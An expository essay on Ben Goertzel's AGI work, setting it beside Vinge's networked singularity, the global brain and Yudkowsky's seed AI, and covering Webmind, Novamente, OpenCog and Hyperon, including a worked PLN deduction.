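# Ben Goertzel on internet intelligence, global brains and standalone AGI

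## Networks or a single machine: the routes to superhuman intelligence that Goertzel set out to combine

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher who has worked since the 1990s on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and act across the range of tasks that people can. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, an intelligence well above the human level in nearly every domain. Some people who share that expectation think engineers will build superintelligence as a single system. Others think it will arise from a network, once the internet connects people and computers so closely that the whole starts to act as a mind.

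Goertzel is unusual in wanting both a networked intelligence and a standalone one. In *Webmind* (2001), he described an AI program his company had been building and predicted that such programs would turn the internet into a coherent mind, with which humanity would then fuse. Each route had a better-known advocate. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote about networks becoming superhumanly intelligent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a single mind from scratch.

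### Vinge and the network that wakes up

In March 1993 Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay launched most later discussion of "the Singularity", his name for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable era after it. Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

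Goertzel took his mechanism for reaching superhuman intelligence from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. This loop, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, which may be fast ("hard") or slow ("soft").

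Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge complained that most people think only of the AI project, and he argued for taking networks and interfaces just as seriously. He grouped these two under intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with tools, interfaces or networks instead of building a separate artificial mind. His main argument was that humans already exist and think, so building on their abilities ought to be easier than first working out what a human mind is and then making a machine that is all of that. He thought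 a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He didn't want less AI research, since each field would benefit the other, but he proposed some amplification projects of his own. For example, he wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams and designers of office software to treat a working group as a "combination organism". He thought the internet, as a joint human and machine tool, was progressing fastest of the items he listed, and wrote that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

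Vinge used one example and one analogy to explain how a network might wake up. The example was USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break down under their own complexity without the help that administrators got from USENET's "group mind". The analogy came from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who pictured the biosphere as a data processor. Vinge saw the internet repeating this a million times faster, with millions of humans as its intelligent agents. In his scenario, connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and computer speed all increase until the whole network wakes up.

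Vinge named no threshold for any of those four quantities. He also didn't explain how millions of separate judgements would add up to one decision, or where the network's goals would come from. USENET did solve problems collectively, but people did the solving, one reply at a time. He described very little of the mechanism. He was drawing attention to research he thought others undervalued, and he never claimed to have a design.

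Fifteen years later, Vinge had refined his list of routes more than his account of how they would work. He wrote the closing piece in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum with pieces by Glenn Zorpette, John Horgan and others, and in it he separated two kinds of network. In the Internet Scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the microprocessors embedded in everyday objects reach that point, and the result is nothing like a human. "Sufficiently effective" is the only criterion in both cases, and whether a network meets it is a matter of judgment. Vinge recognized this problem and thought the Internet Scenario was the most likely of all his scenarios to leave people arguing about whether the Singularity had happened. In *Singularity: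 Vinge responds* (1998), he had recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought the Internet version had happened centuries ago.

### The global brain

A separate group of researchers tried to describe what the network would have to do. They studied the global brain, the idea that people, computers and networks form one system that processes information and may come to act as a mind. Before the internet existed, the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", and H. G. Wells of a "world brain" that would hold all knowledge in one place. Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, added that nobody controls such a system, because its thinking takes place across all its components.

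Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, borrowed his theory of how a global brain would arise from the cybernetician Valentin Turchin. Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the point at which a set of parts becomes a whole that governs them. Single cells became multicellular organisms in this way, and Heylighen expected people and their computers to go through something similar. The idea rests on emergence, in which a whole has patterns that its parts don't have separately. It is a useful label for a kind of event, but it doesn't specify how many parts an emerging whole needs or how tightly they must connect, so the earlier transitions are weak evidence that another is coming.

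Heylighen did have something more concrete. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen had proposed a Web that learns its own links. They copied a rule from neuroscience, due to Donald Hebb, by which two neurons that fire in close succession strengthen their connection. On the Web it works like this:

1. A user opens page A and, soon afterwards, page B. The system raises the weight of the link between them, or creates a link if there is none.
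2. Each page displays only the links whose weight exceeds a minimum. Links that users seldom reinforce eventually disappear.

For retrieval, Heylighen added a third step, which he compared to thinking. A software agent "activates" the pages that fit a user's interests, spreads the activation along the links in proportion to their weights, and collects the pages that become active.

Suppose thousands of readers go from a page on asthma, through a general index, to a page on air pollution. The first two steps create a direct link between the asthma and pollution pages that no author wrote. The third step lets an agent find the pollution page for someone who never typed "pollution".

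A competent programmer could build this, which no one could do with Vinge's waking network. The result would be a good associative memory. Its links would record what users found relevant, but users would still ask the questions and decide what to do about the answers. Heylighen thought the technologies already existed, at least as prototypes or in limited settings, and only had to be streamlined and integrated. That conclusion seems premature, because Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, and nothing in the link rule gives the Web a goal. Heylighen named Goertzel, along with himself and Bollen, as the first researchers to propose concrete technologies for a brain-like internet.

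### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had founded with Brian Atkins, did not want to wait for a network to organize itself. He wanted to build a "seed AI", an AI designed from the start to understand and improve its own design. In an early mailing-list message, he described an AI that rewrites its source code and architecture to become more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it runs out of hardware or is intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he expected the AI to be "initially dumber than human".

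Yudkowsky (2002) set out the theory at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book on AGI that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. He argued that AI had suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He thought of a mind as a "supersystem" of many specialized, interdependent parts, organized on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Evolution has to build such a system through steps that are each immediately useful, but a human designer can change several parts at once with a later use in mind. So the project could begin with a full set of crude subsystems that already work together, a "complete but imbecilic mind", and use whatever intelligence that mind has to help build the rest.

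In the chapter, Yudkowsky also drew a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement that bears directly on networks. He split any self-improving process into an improver and the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant. His example is human culture, where knowledge grows exponentially because it makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the improver, as they would in an AI that edits its own code.

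He did not apply this to the internet, but it applies easily. A network of unaltered people with ever better links between them looks like culture sped up, which is weak self-improvement. An advocate of Vinge's route would have to reply that the network's machines and interfaces are part of the system doing the improving, and that they also get better. Whether that reply works depends on how much of the thinking the machines do, because if they do most of it, the network route has become an AI project.

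Yudkowsky also saw no special merit in groups. He argued that people cooperate on hard problems because nobody can build one big human. Six humans do better than one, but one human does far better than six chimpanzees. AIs could share thoughts and skills directly, so the distinction between a group and an individual might matter little for them, and a project might never have a reason to divide its hardware among several minds. The internet appears late in his plans. *Singularity Analysis* lists spreading into it among the things a seed AI could do once it understood its own architecture.

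### Five questions for both

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in a computer, in a person with a very good interface, or in humanity and its machines taken together, and the number of routes made him more confident that one would succeed. Yudkowsky expected it to arise inside one designed system.

The network route needs bandwidth, interfaces and software for groups, which companies were building anyway. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers on the various routes, many of whom did not know they were taking part. A seed AI, by contrast, has to be built deliberately. In a mailing-list message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort, self-improvement 10 percent, and making the AI "Friendly", or benevolent, the other 10 percent.

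Humans are working components of Vinge's network, and in the 2010 notes he hoped this would let something like humanity guide what came next. He also noted that the human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. He did not think the human-centred routes were clearly safer. In 1993 he had hoped to show that they were, but he gave up, partly because evolution has left people inclined to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder. In Yudkowsky's account, the humans are programmers who do nearly all the improving at first and then share it with the AI. Beyond some point, progress could continue without them.

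*When does self-improvement begin?* Vinge thought amplification was already under way, since any improvement in people's access to information is a small gain over natural intelligence. He expected the runaway to start once something superhuman was driving the research. Yudkowsky wanted self-improvement in the design from the outset but expected little from it early on. At first the AI could do no more than an optimizing compiler, which makes code run faster without changing its algorithm. Only in the last of four stages could it invent a process that adds to its own intelligence in a new way. He described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Even so, he thought an AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human eyesight, might program better than people well before it matched their general intelligence. In 2001, Goertzel suspected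 Yudkowsky of introducing self-modification too soon.

Vinge expected the speed of takeoff to depend on the route. In the 1998 message, he saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI, but expected a probably very "gentle" one from "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single organism. He ranked the outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet on them. A very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems came first, and no Singularity at all, because people never master complex software, came second. Metaman tied for third with intelligence amplification. He therefore ranked a network of devices above one that includes people. In his 2008 article, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, he also imagined a scenario very close to a seed AI, in which a research group's experiment "finally gets things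 right" and transforms the world within hours.

In 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would start or how quickly it would then run, and he refused to extrapolate from the exponential growth of culture in either direction. But he argued that an AI would not stay near the human level for long, partly because of hardware. Over about five million years, the prefrontal cortex of human ancestors grew roughly sixfold relative to what a primate of their size would have. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. A project with a striking result might not have to wait that long, because it could attract the money for a machine hundreds of times larger. This is a decent reason to think the human level is no natural stopping point, though it leaves open whether progress beyond that level would take days or decades.

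Goertzel agrees with Yudkowsky that somebody has to design a mind, and with Vinge that the network, including the people in it, can become a mind.

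## Webmind and the plan for an intelligent internet

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, Goertzel wrote that the Web was like the mind of a very young child and would grow into a "global Web mind" over the next couple of decades. He thought this might soon happen spontaneously, though hardly anyone was working on it.

Goertzel still wanted to influence how the Web became intelligent. Most members of a mailing list on the global brain believed that commercial software was already making it intelligent without help from theorists, but Goertzel thought a random collection of clever programs was no more likely to form a mind than a random tangle of brain tissue. He proposed that websites run a program called WebMind, which would treat every page as an active agent that looks for related pages and links itself to them. Activity would spread from site to site,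 and together the sites would form a single mind. The mind had to be spread across many sites because no computer of the time was powerful enough to hold one. A purpose-built supercomputer wouldn't help much either. With chip speeds doubling every 18 months, a machine of 100,000 top chips that took three years to build would be only as powerful as 25,000 new chips by the time it was ready.

By 2001 Goertzel had reversed the plan. He now thought a few dozen powerful PCs could run nearly everything a mind needs, so he would build a mind first and let it change the internet afterwards. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that no one person could create a global brain, but that a program that could read the internet, understand much of it and put new information back might jolt the whole net into a different state. He developed the theory in a nine-chapter draft,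 *Wild Computing* (1999), and then in a fifteen-chapter book, *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001).

In his introduction to a 2011 interview with Heylighen, published by the futurist think tank IEET, Goertzel said his book centred on using powerful AI to deliberately guide the intelligence of the world's networks. Heylighen put less weight on design. He thought a global brain was too complex for anyone to specify fully, though people could contribute parts of it, such as the Web or Wikipedia.

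### A mind made of agents

Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in a complex environment. This definition covers only what a system does, so a machine could qualify without resembling a brain or passing for a person in conversation. Webmind's environment was to be the internet. The goals for its first version included talking with people in simple English, learning what information they wanted, exchanging knowledge with other AIs and predicting economic data from numbers and news. Goertzel thought these goals were complex enough to meet his definition but conceded that this judgment was subjective. His definition therefore has much the same weakness as Vinge's "sufficiently effective" network.

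Pei Wang, the company's director of research, defined intelligence in a related way, roughly as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A real system has limited memory, faces deadlines and must guess when it can't be certain. Much of Webmind's design follows from this.

The rest follows from the psynet model ("psy" for mind, "net" for network), a theory Goertzel had worked out in four academic books. In this model, a mind is a population of agents that recognize patterns in one another and in the world, and that create, transform and destroy one another. Agents pass attention to related agents. Any single agent may soon vanish, but a group can last if its members keep re-creating each other. If A and B together produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B, then all three kinds of agent persist. Goertzel thought that thoughts and feelings were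 self-sustaining groups of this sort.

The agents also organize themselves into a hierarchy, from the specific to the general, and an overlapping, looser web of associations. Goertzel compared the combination to a library catalogue that keeps reorganizing itself. The agents that recognize the mind as a whole make up its "self".

The model was a weak guide for an engineer. Goertzel said in the 1990s essay that nobody had demonstrated it in any specific way and that it was only consistent with what researchers knew about minds, but a theory this general can be consistent with a great deal. He programmed a version in 1994, but it ran out of memory and did little else.

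### How Webmind was meant to think

Webmind was a more practical attempt. Most of its agents were either nodes, which stood for things like words, concepts, goals and procedures, or links, which stood for the relations between them. It had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link.

Goertzel used the example "Birds fly, flying objects can fall, so birds can fall" to explain why a mind forgets and why it then needs inference. The example can be extended beyond his use of it to cover Webmind's other main processes. They all ran in parallel but are easier to follow in sequence.

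1. Webmind reads some articles about birds. It creates nodes for "bird", for "flying thing" and for the particular birds in the text, with links recording, say, that a certain gull flew.
2. Another article mentions birds, which activates the "bird" node. The activation spreads along links to related nodes, as in a neural network, and "flying thing" becomes active too.
3. A formula combines each node's activation with how useful recent work on it has been. The result is the node's importance, which decides how much processor time it gets.
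4. "Wanderers", agents that move around the network, pick pairs of nodes, compare the links the two already have and build new ones. A wanderer might now add an inheritance link from "bird" to "flying thing", meaning that a bird can count as a flying thing.
5. The system deletes nodes and links of low importance. The gull disappears, but "birds fly" survives. Goertzel thought forgetting was unavoidable, because agents that keep creating agents will fill any memory.
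6. Inference picks important nodes it hasn't dealt with lately and looks for logical relations between them. Webmind has no record of a bird falling, either because it forgot the case or because it never read of one. So it combines "birds fly" with "flying things can fall" and adds the conclusion. The logic allows for uncertainty, as it has to in a world with penguins.
7. A user asks whether birds can fall, and Webmind's procedure for answering questions only looks up stored facts. If it often fails in this way, the system registers an important goal that it is not meeting. It rates its existing procedures, assembles new ones from parts that have helped with similar goals, and crosses and mutates the best. One of the offspring might look for a stored fact first and call on inference if there is none. Goertzel called this "schema learning".

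Most of these methods had precedents. Neural networks already used spreading activation, Wang had developed the approach to reasoning in his earlier research, and the crossing and mutating came from genetic programming. Goertzel bet that the methods would do much more on one shared network, where each could use the others' results. Loose associations would guide inference, and inference would be used to evaluate the new concepts that evolution-like methods produced. He described the outcome as a metasystem transition inside the machine, in which modules that can each do one thing become a mind when every module serves the whole. His later designs, Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon, reuse this idea.

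### From one mind to the whole net

Schema learning needed far more computing power than anything else in Webmind, but it could run in the background. Goertzel planned to run it on Webworld, a lighter sister program for ordinary PCs. Volunteers would download Webworld as they did SETI@home, which used people's idle computers to analyse radio signals from space. Webmind would send learning problems to thousands or even millions of these machines, which could also exchange agents and messages with each other.

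Webworld was one part of an architecture that Goertzel sketched for the entire internet of the following five years. It had three tiers:

- Client computers belong to ordinary users. Some only display results, while others run Webworld or something like it and lend their spare capacity.
- Commercial servers process sales, keep track of stock and so on.
- AI servers come in clusters, and each cluster is an individual mind, either a Webmind or some other AI. They give problems to the client machines and supply the commercial servers with intelligence as a paid service. Yahoo, for example, might keep a cluster of its own behind its portal.

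Goertzel expected two metasystem transitions to follow. In the first, the net would become a coherent mind. In 2001, the natural way to explain something on the net was to talk about individual parts of the net, such as a website, an email virus or a shopping bot. After the transition, the natural explanation of any part would refer to the whole. This criterion is better than Vinge's because two people could at least compare their explanations and see which was simpler, though Goertzel proposed no way to measure it.

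He also wrote that, from outside, the change would look like AI agents bargaining on behalf of websites, users, companies and governments. Producers would deal directly with consumers, with no middlemen except those who supply information.

In the second transition, this Web mind fuses with the people who use it. Every appliance would be connected, and an AI would elaborate each thought a person put into words and link it to what others had said elsewhere. Goertzel put it more drastically in the book, writing that the global brain would lead to "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it", in a passage excerpted on organism.earth's *creating internet intelligence* page.

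Some people on the 1990s mailing lists found this prospect alarming. Paulo Garrido argued that society should be a tool for enlarging individual freedom, and that if it turned into an organism with a brain, people should most probably kill it. Peter Russell, who wrote a book on the global brain before the Web existed, worried that it would inherit human selfishness and go insane. Goertzel replied to Russell that sanity was an engineering problem, which designers could solve by getting the parts of the system to understand one another. But he saw that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest one. He answered Garrido that people never manage to resist a new technology for long, which may be true but doesn't address Garrido's question of whether they should.

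By the 2011 interview, Goertzel was less relaxed about freedom. He told Heylighen that surroundings have always influenced people unconsciously, but that a well-organized global brain with its own goals would do it on purpose. People might feel as free as before but in some sense be less free.

The plan therefore relies on emergence both within each Webmind and across the net, through mechanisms that have little in common. Inside a Webmind, every process works on the same nodes and links, one formula allots all processor time, and the system deletes what it doesn't find useful. The clusters on the net would share a language but have separate memories, different owners and different goals. Goertzel called the result "halfway between a society of AI's and an emergent mind". The 1990s design needed only one mechanism, since activity was to spread between websites just as it did within one. Once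 each cluster was to be a mind in its own right, success inside a Webmind was no longer much evidence that the net as a whole would cohere.

Reschke, who reviewed *Creating Internet Intelligence* in 2005 for a journal of social simulation, admired the book but thought it neglected evolutionary principles, which might decide what happens when adaptive agents interact and programs merge. He also thought Goertzel conflated emergence that comes from interaction with emergence that comes from combination. Webmind itself used plenty of evolution, so the first criticism applies most to the internet as a whole. Designers decide what counts as useful within a single Webmind, but on an open network the agents that earn money or copy themselves well would spread, whether or not they make the whole more intelligent.

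### What the company built

Goertzel and five co-founders started Webmind in 1997, at first under the name Intelligenesis. At the peak, about 50 scientists and engineers on four continents worked on the AI, and the total staff reached 130. In early 2001 the team completed version 0.5, the first to include all the modules in one system running across many machines. It had more than 750,000 lines of Java code. By Goertzel's estimate it was "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach". It also had hundreds of interacting parameters, and the team couldn't find good values for them because every experiment took so long.

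The slowness left the main idea untested. Intelligence was supposed to emerge when all the processes ran together, but Goertzel reported that the team had been unable to try all of them in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. The teaching had not started either. He had planned to raise a "Baby Webmind" in a small world of files and directories, with a chat window and buttons for reward and punishment, but this part was not yet working when the company closed. Baby Webmind was to understand moving house, for instance, by analogy with moving a file between directories.

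Some pieces did reach customers. Webmind Inc. exported rules about how words and concepts relate from the unfinished engine, and used them in a search engine and in a program that sorted documents, such as messages about a company's shares, into categories. Goertzel put the sorting program's accuracy at 98 percent, against 40 to 60 percent for competing products. A separate program predicted markets from news and prices, and a small hedge fund traded on its predictions. These products were useful for narrow tasks, and none needed to run the full engine.

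The company closed on April 2, 2001. That month Goertzel forecast that, with new funding, a first full version would be ready in 9 to 24 months and could rewrite its own source code within another couple of years. He expected moderately intelligent conversations in 2002 and a transformed net economy within ten years.

None of this happened on time. By 2005 Reschke was describing the project as closed, though Goertzel was still pursuing its ideas. In 2011, when the ten years were up, people still bought from retailers without AI agents to bargain for them. That year Goertzel told Heylighen that the existing global brain was not organized to take on problems much harder than those individuals could handle.

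The forecast for Webmind depended on money, so its failure is weak evidence about the design. Goertzel's earlier record is harder to excuse. In the 1990s essay he promised a public prototype for mid-1997. During 1999 his team thought real intelligence was "just around the corner", but then they had to rewrite the core of the system from scratch. At the end of 2000 they again thought they had almost achieved real intelligence.

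Goertzel blamed the closure mostly on business problems. An overseas media company had agreed to invest in the summer of 2000, negotiated for eight months and then pulled out as the market for technology companies collapsed. None of Webmind's products was easy to market, and the company learned too late to charge customers for help using them. He denied that slow progress on the AI had to put the company out of business. Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, had kept going since 1984 without producing a thinking machine.

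This is a fair account of why the money ran out. Goertzel's main comment on the engine was that research is inefficient and that his team had to go down dead ends to learn what to build. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C, which Goertzel saw as a new reason for optimism.

### When should an AI start rewriting itself?

Yudkowsky visited the company in New York in 2000. Goertzel recalled 25 years later, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, that Yudkowsky had come to persuade Goertzel and his colleagues to stop or, failing that, to think very hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which he was developing to create AGI himself.

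Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed, among other things, about how quickly an AI would become more intelligent. In an October 2000 message, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine a friendly AI that gets smarter slowly and still operates within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

Goertzel set out his own sequence in April 2001:

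1. Someone builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can talk to and teach.
2. People teach it programming languages, algorithms and data structures.
3. It starts to write, optimize and rewrite simple programs.
4. Once it has substantial experience of software engineering and knows enough mathematics and AI, it begins to improve itself, and the takeoff starts.

Goertzel suspected that Yudkowsky wanted to use self-modification from the start, as a means of reaching even a fairly intelligent AI. He objected that a program small enough to modify itself easily is not intelligent. He thought such a program was closer to a primitive form of artificial life, and that waiting for it to become a mind would mean repeating something like the evolution of life on Earth. A program that is intelligent on affordable hardware needs many specialized structures, which make it large, intricate and hard to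 improve. He had some experience of this from Webmind, where schema learning already used more computing power than any other task. Rewriting itself would be another case of schema learning, in which the procedure Webmind had to learn was the whole of Webmind.

This is a good argument against starting from a tiny self-modifying program, but Yudkowsky wanted to start with a full set of crude subsystems and expected little from self-improvement until much later. Goertzel admitted that he found Yudkowsky's writings unclear on the point and wasn't certain the approach was wrong. They still disagreed about whether an AI should be designed from the start to understand its own code or, as Goertzel preferred, learn programming as a student would. Even with Goertzel's approach, Webmind would have needed special help. He planned to translate its Java code into a form it could reason about, and thought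 programmers might have to encode knowledge of algorithms by hand.

In a February 2002 mailing-list thread with Yudkowsky, Goertzel distinguished three depths of self-modification. A human brain changes its high-level ways of learning while the low-level ones stay fixed. An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or alter how its neurons conduct signals. A third kind of brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. By this measure, a Webmind that learned new procedures while its Java code stayed the same would be modifying itself only as deeply as a human brain does, and his fourth step requires deeper changes.

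Goertzel expected the climb from there to superhuman intelligence to take a few years, "not minutes". The difficulty of modifying a complicated program is a good reason to expect self-improvement to start late, but a weaker reason to expect it to go slowly after that. By the fourth step the AI is a skilled programmer, and each success makes it a better one. Yudkowsky's fallback request was to design for the fast case anyway, which didn't require him and Goertzel to agree on the speed.

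## Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon: the designs for a standalone general intelligence

After Webmind closed in 2001, Goertzel started again with a team that included Pei Wang and Cassio Pennachin. Their Novamente Cognition Engine was to be a standalone AGI, a general intelligence that engineers design and build as one bounded system. In 2008 they released large parts of it as open-source software under the name OpenCog. Around 2020 some of OpenCog's developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

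In Novamente, Goertzel kept Webmind's nodes and links and its mixture of logic, evolution and attention, but dropped the idea that every node should be an agent. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) explains that Webmind's main loop went through the agents, and each agent carried out its own functions. Novamente's main loop instead went through processes such as reasoning, and each process worked on the nodes and links. Goertzel made the change because ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart. He thought Webmind's design would better suit a machine with many thousands of independent processors. Still, the change took him some distance from the psynet model and its population of agents.

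Goertzel's designs came to rely less on both agents and the internet. He concluded that the infrastructure of the 1990s was inadequate for a mind spread across a network, and he built Novamente around a central knowledge base. Hyperon again allows a system to be spread across a network. Its developers can choose how far to decentralize a system and can run it on a blockchain. In 2026, the internet also became a mind's environment again, in an agent called OmegaClaw.

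### A shared memory and what works on it

All three systems keep their knowledge, goals and programs in the Atomspace, a shared graph of nodes and links. A link can join more than two nodes, and can point to another link. Representing "Anna doubts that gulls swim" requires a link that points to another link, because what Anna doubts is a relation between gulls and swimming.

Hyperon's design combines the Atomspace with these components, among others:

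- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from uncertain premises.
- MOSES evolves programs. It starts from a simple program, expands it step by step into many variants, and uses probabilistic models to guide the search.
- ECAN, short for "economic attention allocation", gives nodes and links scores for short-term and long-term importance. Importance spreads along the links, much as it did in Webmind, and the other processes use the scores to choose what to work on.
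- MeTTa, which is new in Hyperon, is a programming language for writing the other components.

A MeTTa program is part of the Atomspace graph. Its basic operation is to search the graph for a pattern and fill in the pattern's variables. If the graph contains the rule that humans are mortal and the fact that Plato is human, a one-line query returns the conclusion that Plato is mortal. The rule is an ordinary entry in the graph, so another program can look it up, reason about it or replace it. A program can also rewrite itself completely by adding and removing entries in its own code.

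Goertzel decided in the 1990s that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing programming languages, because those who did tended to spend their careers on languages instead of AGI. He made an exception for MeTTa because his team had already built many prototypes and knew what it wanted to write. A system written in MeTTa can reason about its own code without translating it first, which Webmind had to do. This makes it easy for the system to modify itself, but doesn't help it tell good modifications from bad ones.

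### A PLN deduction in numbers

*Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) argues that logic underlies all thought, including thought that people call irrational, provided the logic can handle uncertainty. The system it describes, PLN, therefore attaches two numbers to each statement: a strength, which is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and a confidence, which is how certain that estimate is.

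Suppose a nature reserve has 1,000 animals. Of these, 200 are birds, and 80 percent of the birds can fly. Counting bats and insects, 300 of the animals can fly. On one beach, 90 percent of the animals are birds. PLN can estimate what share of the beach animals fly, using the standard deduction formula that Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, sets out:

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

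Here A stands for beach animals, B for birds and C for animals that fly. So s_AB is 0.9, s_BC is 0.8, s_B is 0.2 and s_C is 0.3.

1. Birds that fly make up 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the beach animals.
2. The reserve has 160 flying birds, which leaves 140 fliers among its 800 other animals. That is a share of 0.175.
3. The other 10 percent of the beach animals therefore add 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.0175.
4. The estimated strength is 0.72 + 0.0175 = 0.7375.

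The first step assumes that the same share of birds can fly on the beach as elsewhere (A and C are independent within B). The third step needs the same assumption for animals that aren't birds. If the beach has 40 animals and its 36 birds are all penguins, every premise still holds and the formula still gives 74 percent, but at most 4 of the 40 animals can fly.

Goertzel concedes that the independence assumption is crude. He offers an alternative that represents each category as a sphere in a space of features, but he calls that crude too. In this case the alternative gives 0.72, so it also fails to account for the penguins.

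Confidence wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it reflects the evidence for the premises, not whether the independence assumption holds. It distinguishes a guess from a well-tested estimate. A coin's estimated chance of heads might be 0.5 after two tosses or after 2,000, but the confidence would be higher after 2,000. When the probabilities of the categories are very uncertain, Goertzel approximates the confidence of a conclusion by multiplying the confidences of its premises. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 then give 0.54, so confidence falls quickly over a long chain of reasoning. Goertzel and colleagues also developed a fuller version, in which the system might estimate a 90 percent chance that the strength will be between 0.6 and 0.8 after ten more observations.

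### When one method gets stuck

Goertzel's main reason for combining methods is cognitive synergy, his claim that different learning methods sharing one memory can rescue each other where each alone would get stuck. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a case in which MOSES fails to find a procedure with high confidence and turns to PLN. A household robot that has to find its owner's keys makes this concrete:

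1. MOSES starts with a program that searches the kitchen table, then tries variants that search other parts of the kitchen. None of them finds the keys, so no variant is better than the rest and MOSES has nothing to build on.
2. PLN looks for relevant knowledge in the Atomspace. It finds that the keys are usually in a coat and that coats usually hang in the hall, and it deduces that the keys are probably in the hall.
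3. MOSES begins again from a program that goes to the hall. Its variants can now compete over something useful, such as the best way to search a coat.

PLN could also get stuck if the Atomspace held thousands of facts about keys. ECAN might then help by raising the importance of coats, because the robot had recently picked one up.

In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) defines cognitive synergy in terms of one method helping another. A second method helps the first if translating the problem into the second method's terms, solving it there and translating the answer back takes fewer resources than continuing with the first method. The second method must be able to use a half-finished solution, which is why Goertzel wants a shared memory.

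Goertzel admitted in 2017 that his arguments about particular pairs of methods were "hand-wavy", and he had little data to replace them. In a 2026 post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he wrote that his team still lacked a set of tasks for measuring whether a new component made the system more generally intelligent. He proposed building one. To evaluate three components, the team would test the system with none of them, with each alone, with each pair and with all three. If the full set improved performance more than the smaller sets predict, that would be evidence of synergy.

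This would be a good experiment, and Webmind was too slow to run it in 2001. A negative result might not settle much, though, because Goertzel thinks 20 components could produce a jump in ability that no 19 of them would. But he accepts that a worthwhile component should improve some measurements as soon as it is added, which is easy to test.

### Demonstrations and measurements

So far, these systems have mostly been used for demonstrations. Novamente produced research papers and what Goertzel describes as limited practical deployments, especially in language processing and signal analysis. An article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC lists pilots of Hyperon in games, bioinformatics, mathematics and social robotics, but gives no numbers. Goertzel also worked with David Hanson on the humanoid robot Sophia. In a 2026 post, *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he recalled telling people that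 Sophia was less savvy and self-aware than it appeared, though many didn't listen.

Speed has been a problem since Webmind. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to a deep learning library, they found OpenCog considerably slower than modern neural network software. In 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group of projects that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, released the first alpha version of the Hyperon framework. Goertzel told DL Research that it turns AGI architecture into "something you can actually deploy", partly because a new engine called MORK makes the Atomspace fast. MORK's documentation describes a "potential" to speed up important uses by thousands to millions of times, but this is a hope rather than a benchmark result. On their forum, Hyperon developers describe one version of MeTTa as "hundreds of times faster", but it covers only part of the language.

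OmegaClaw is the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can easily chat with. Goertzel had seen OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model in a loop to use a computer and the internet on its own. He liked the idea but thought the code was a mess. Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, wrote a new version in about 200 lines of MeTTa. A language model handles the conversation, and the Atomspace serves as the agent's memory, recording what it did and why. The agent can search the internet when its reasoning needs another premise.

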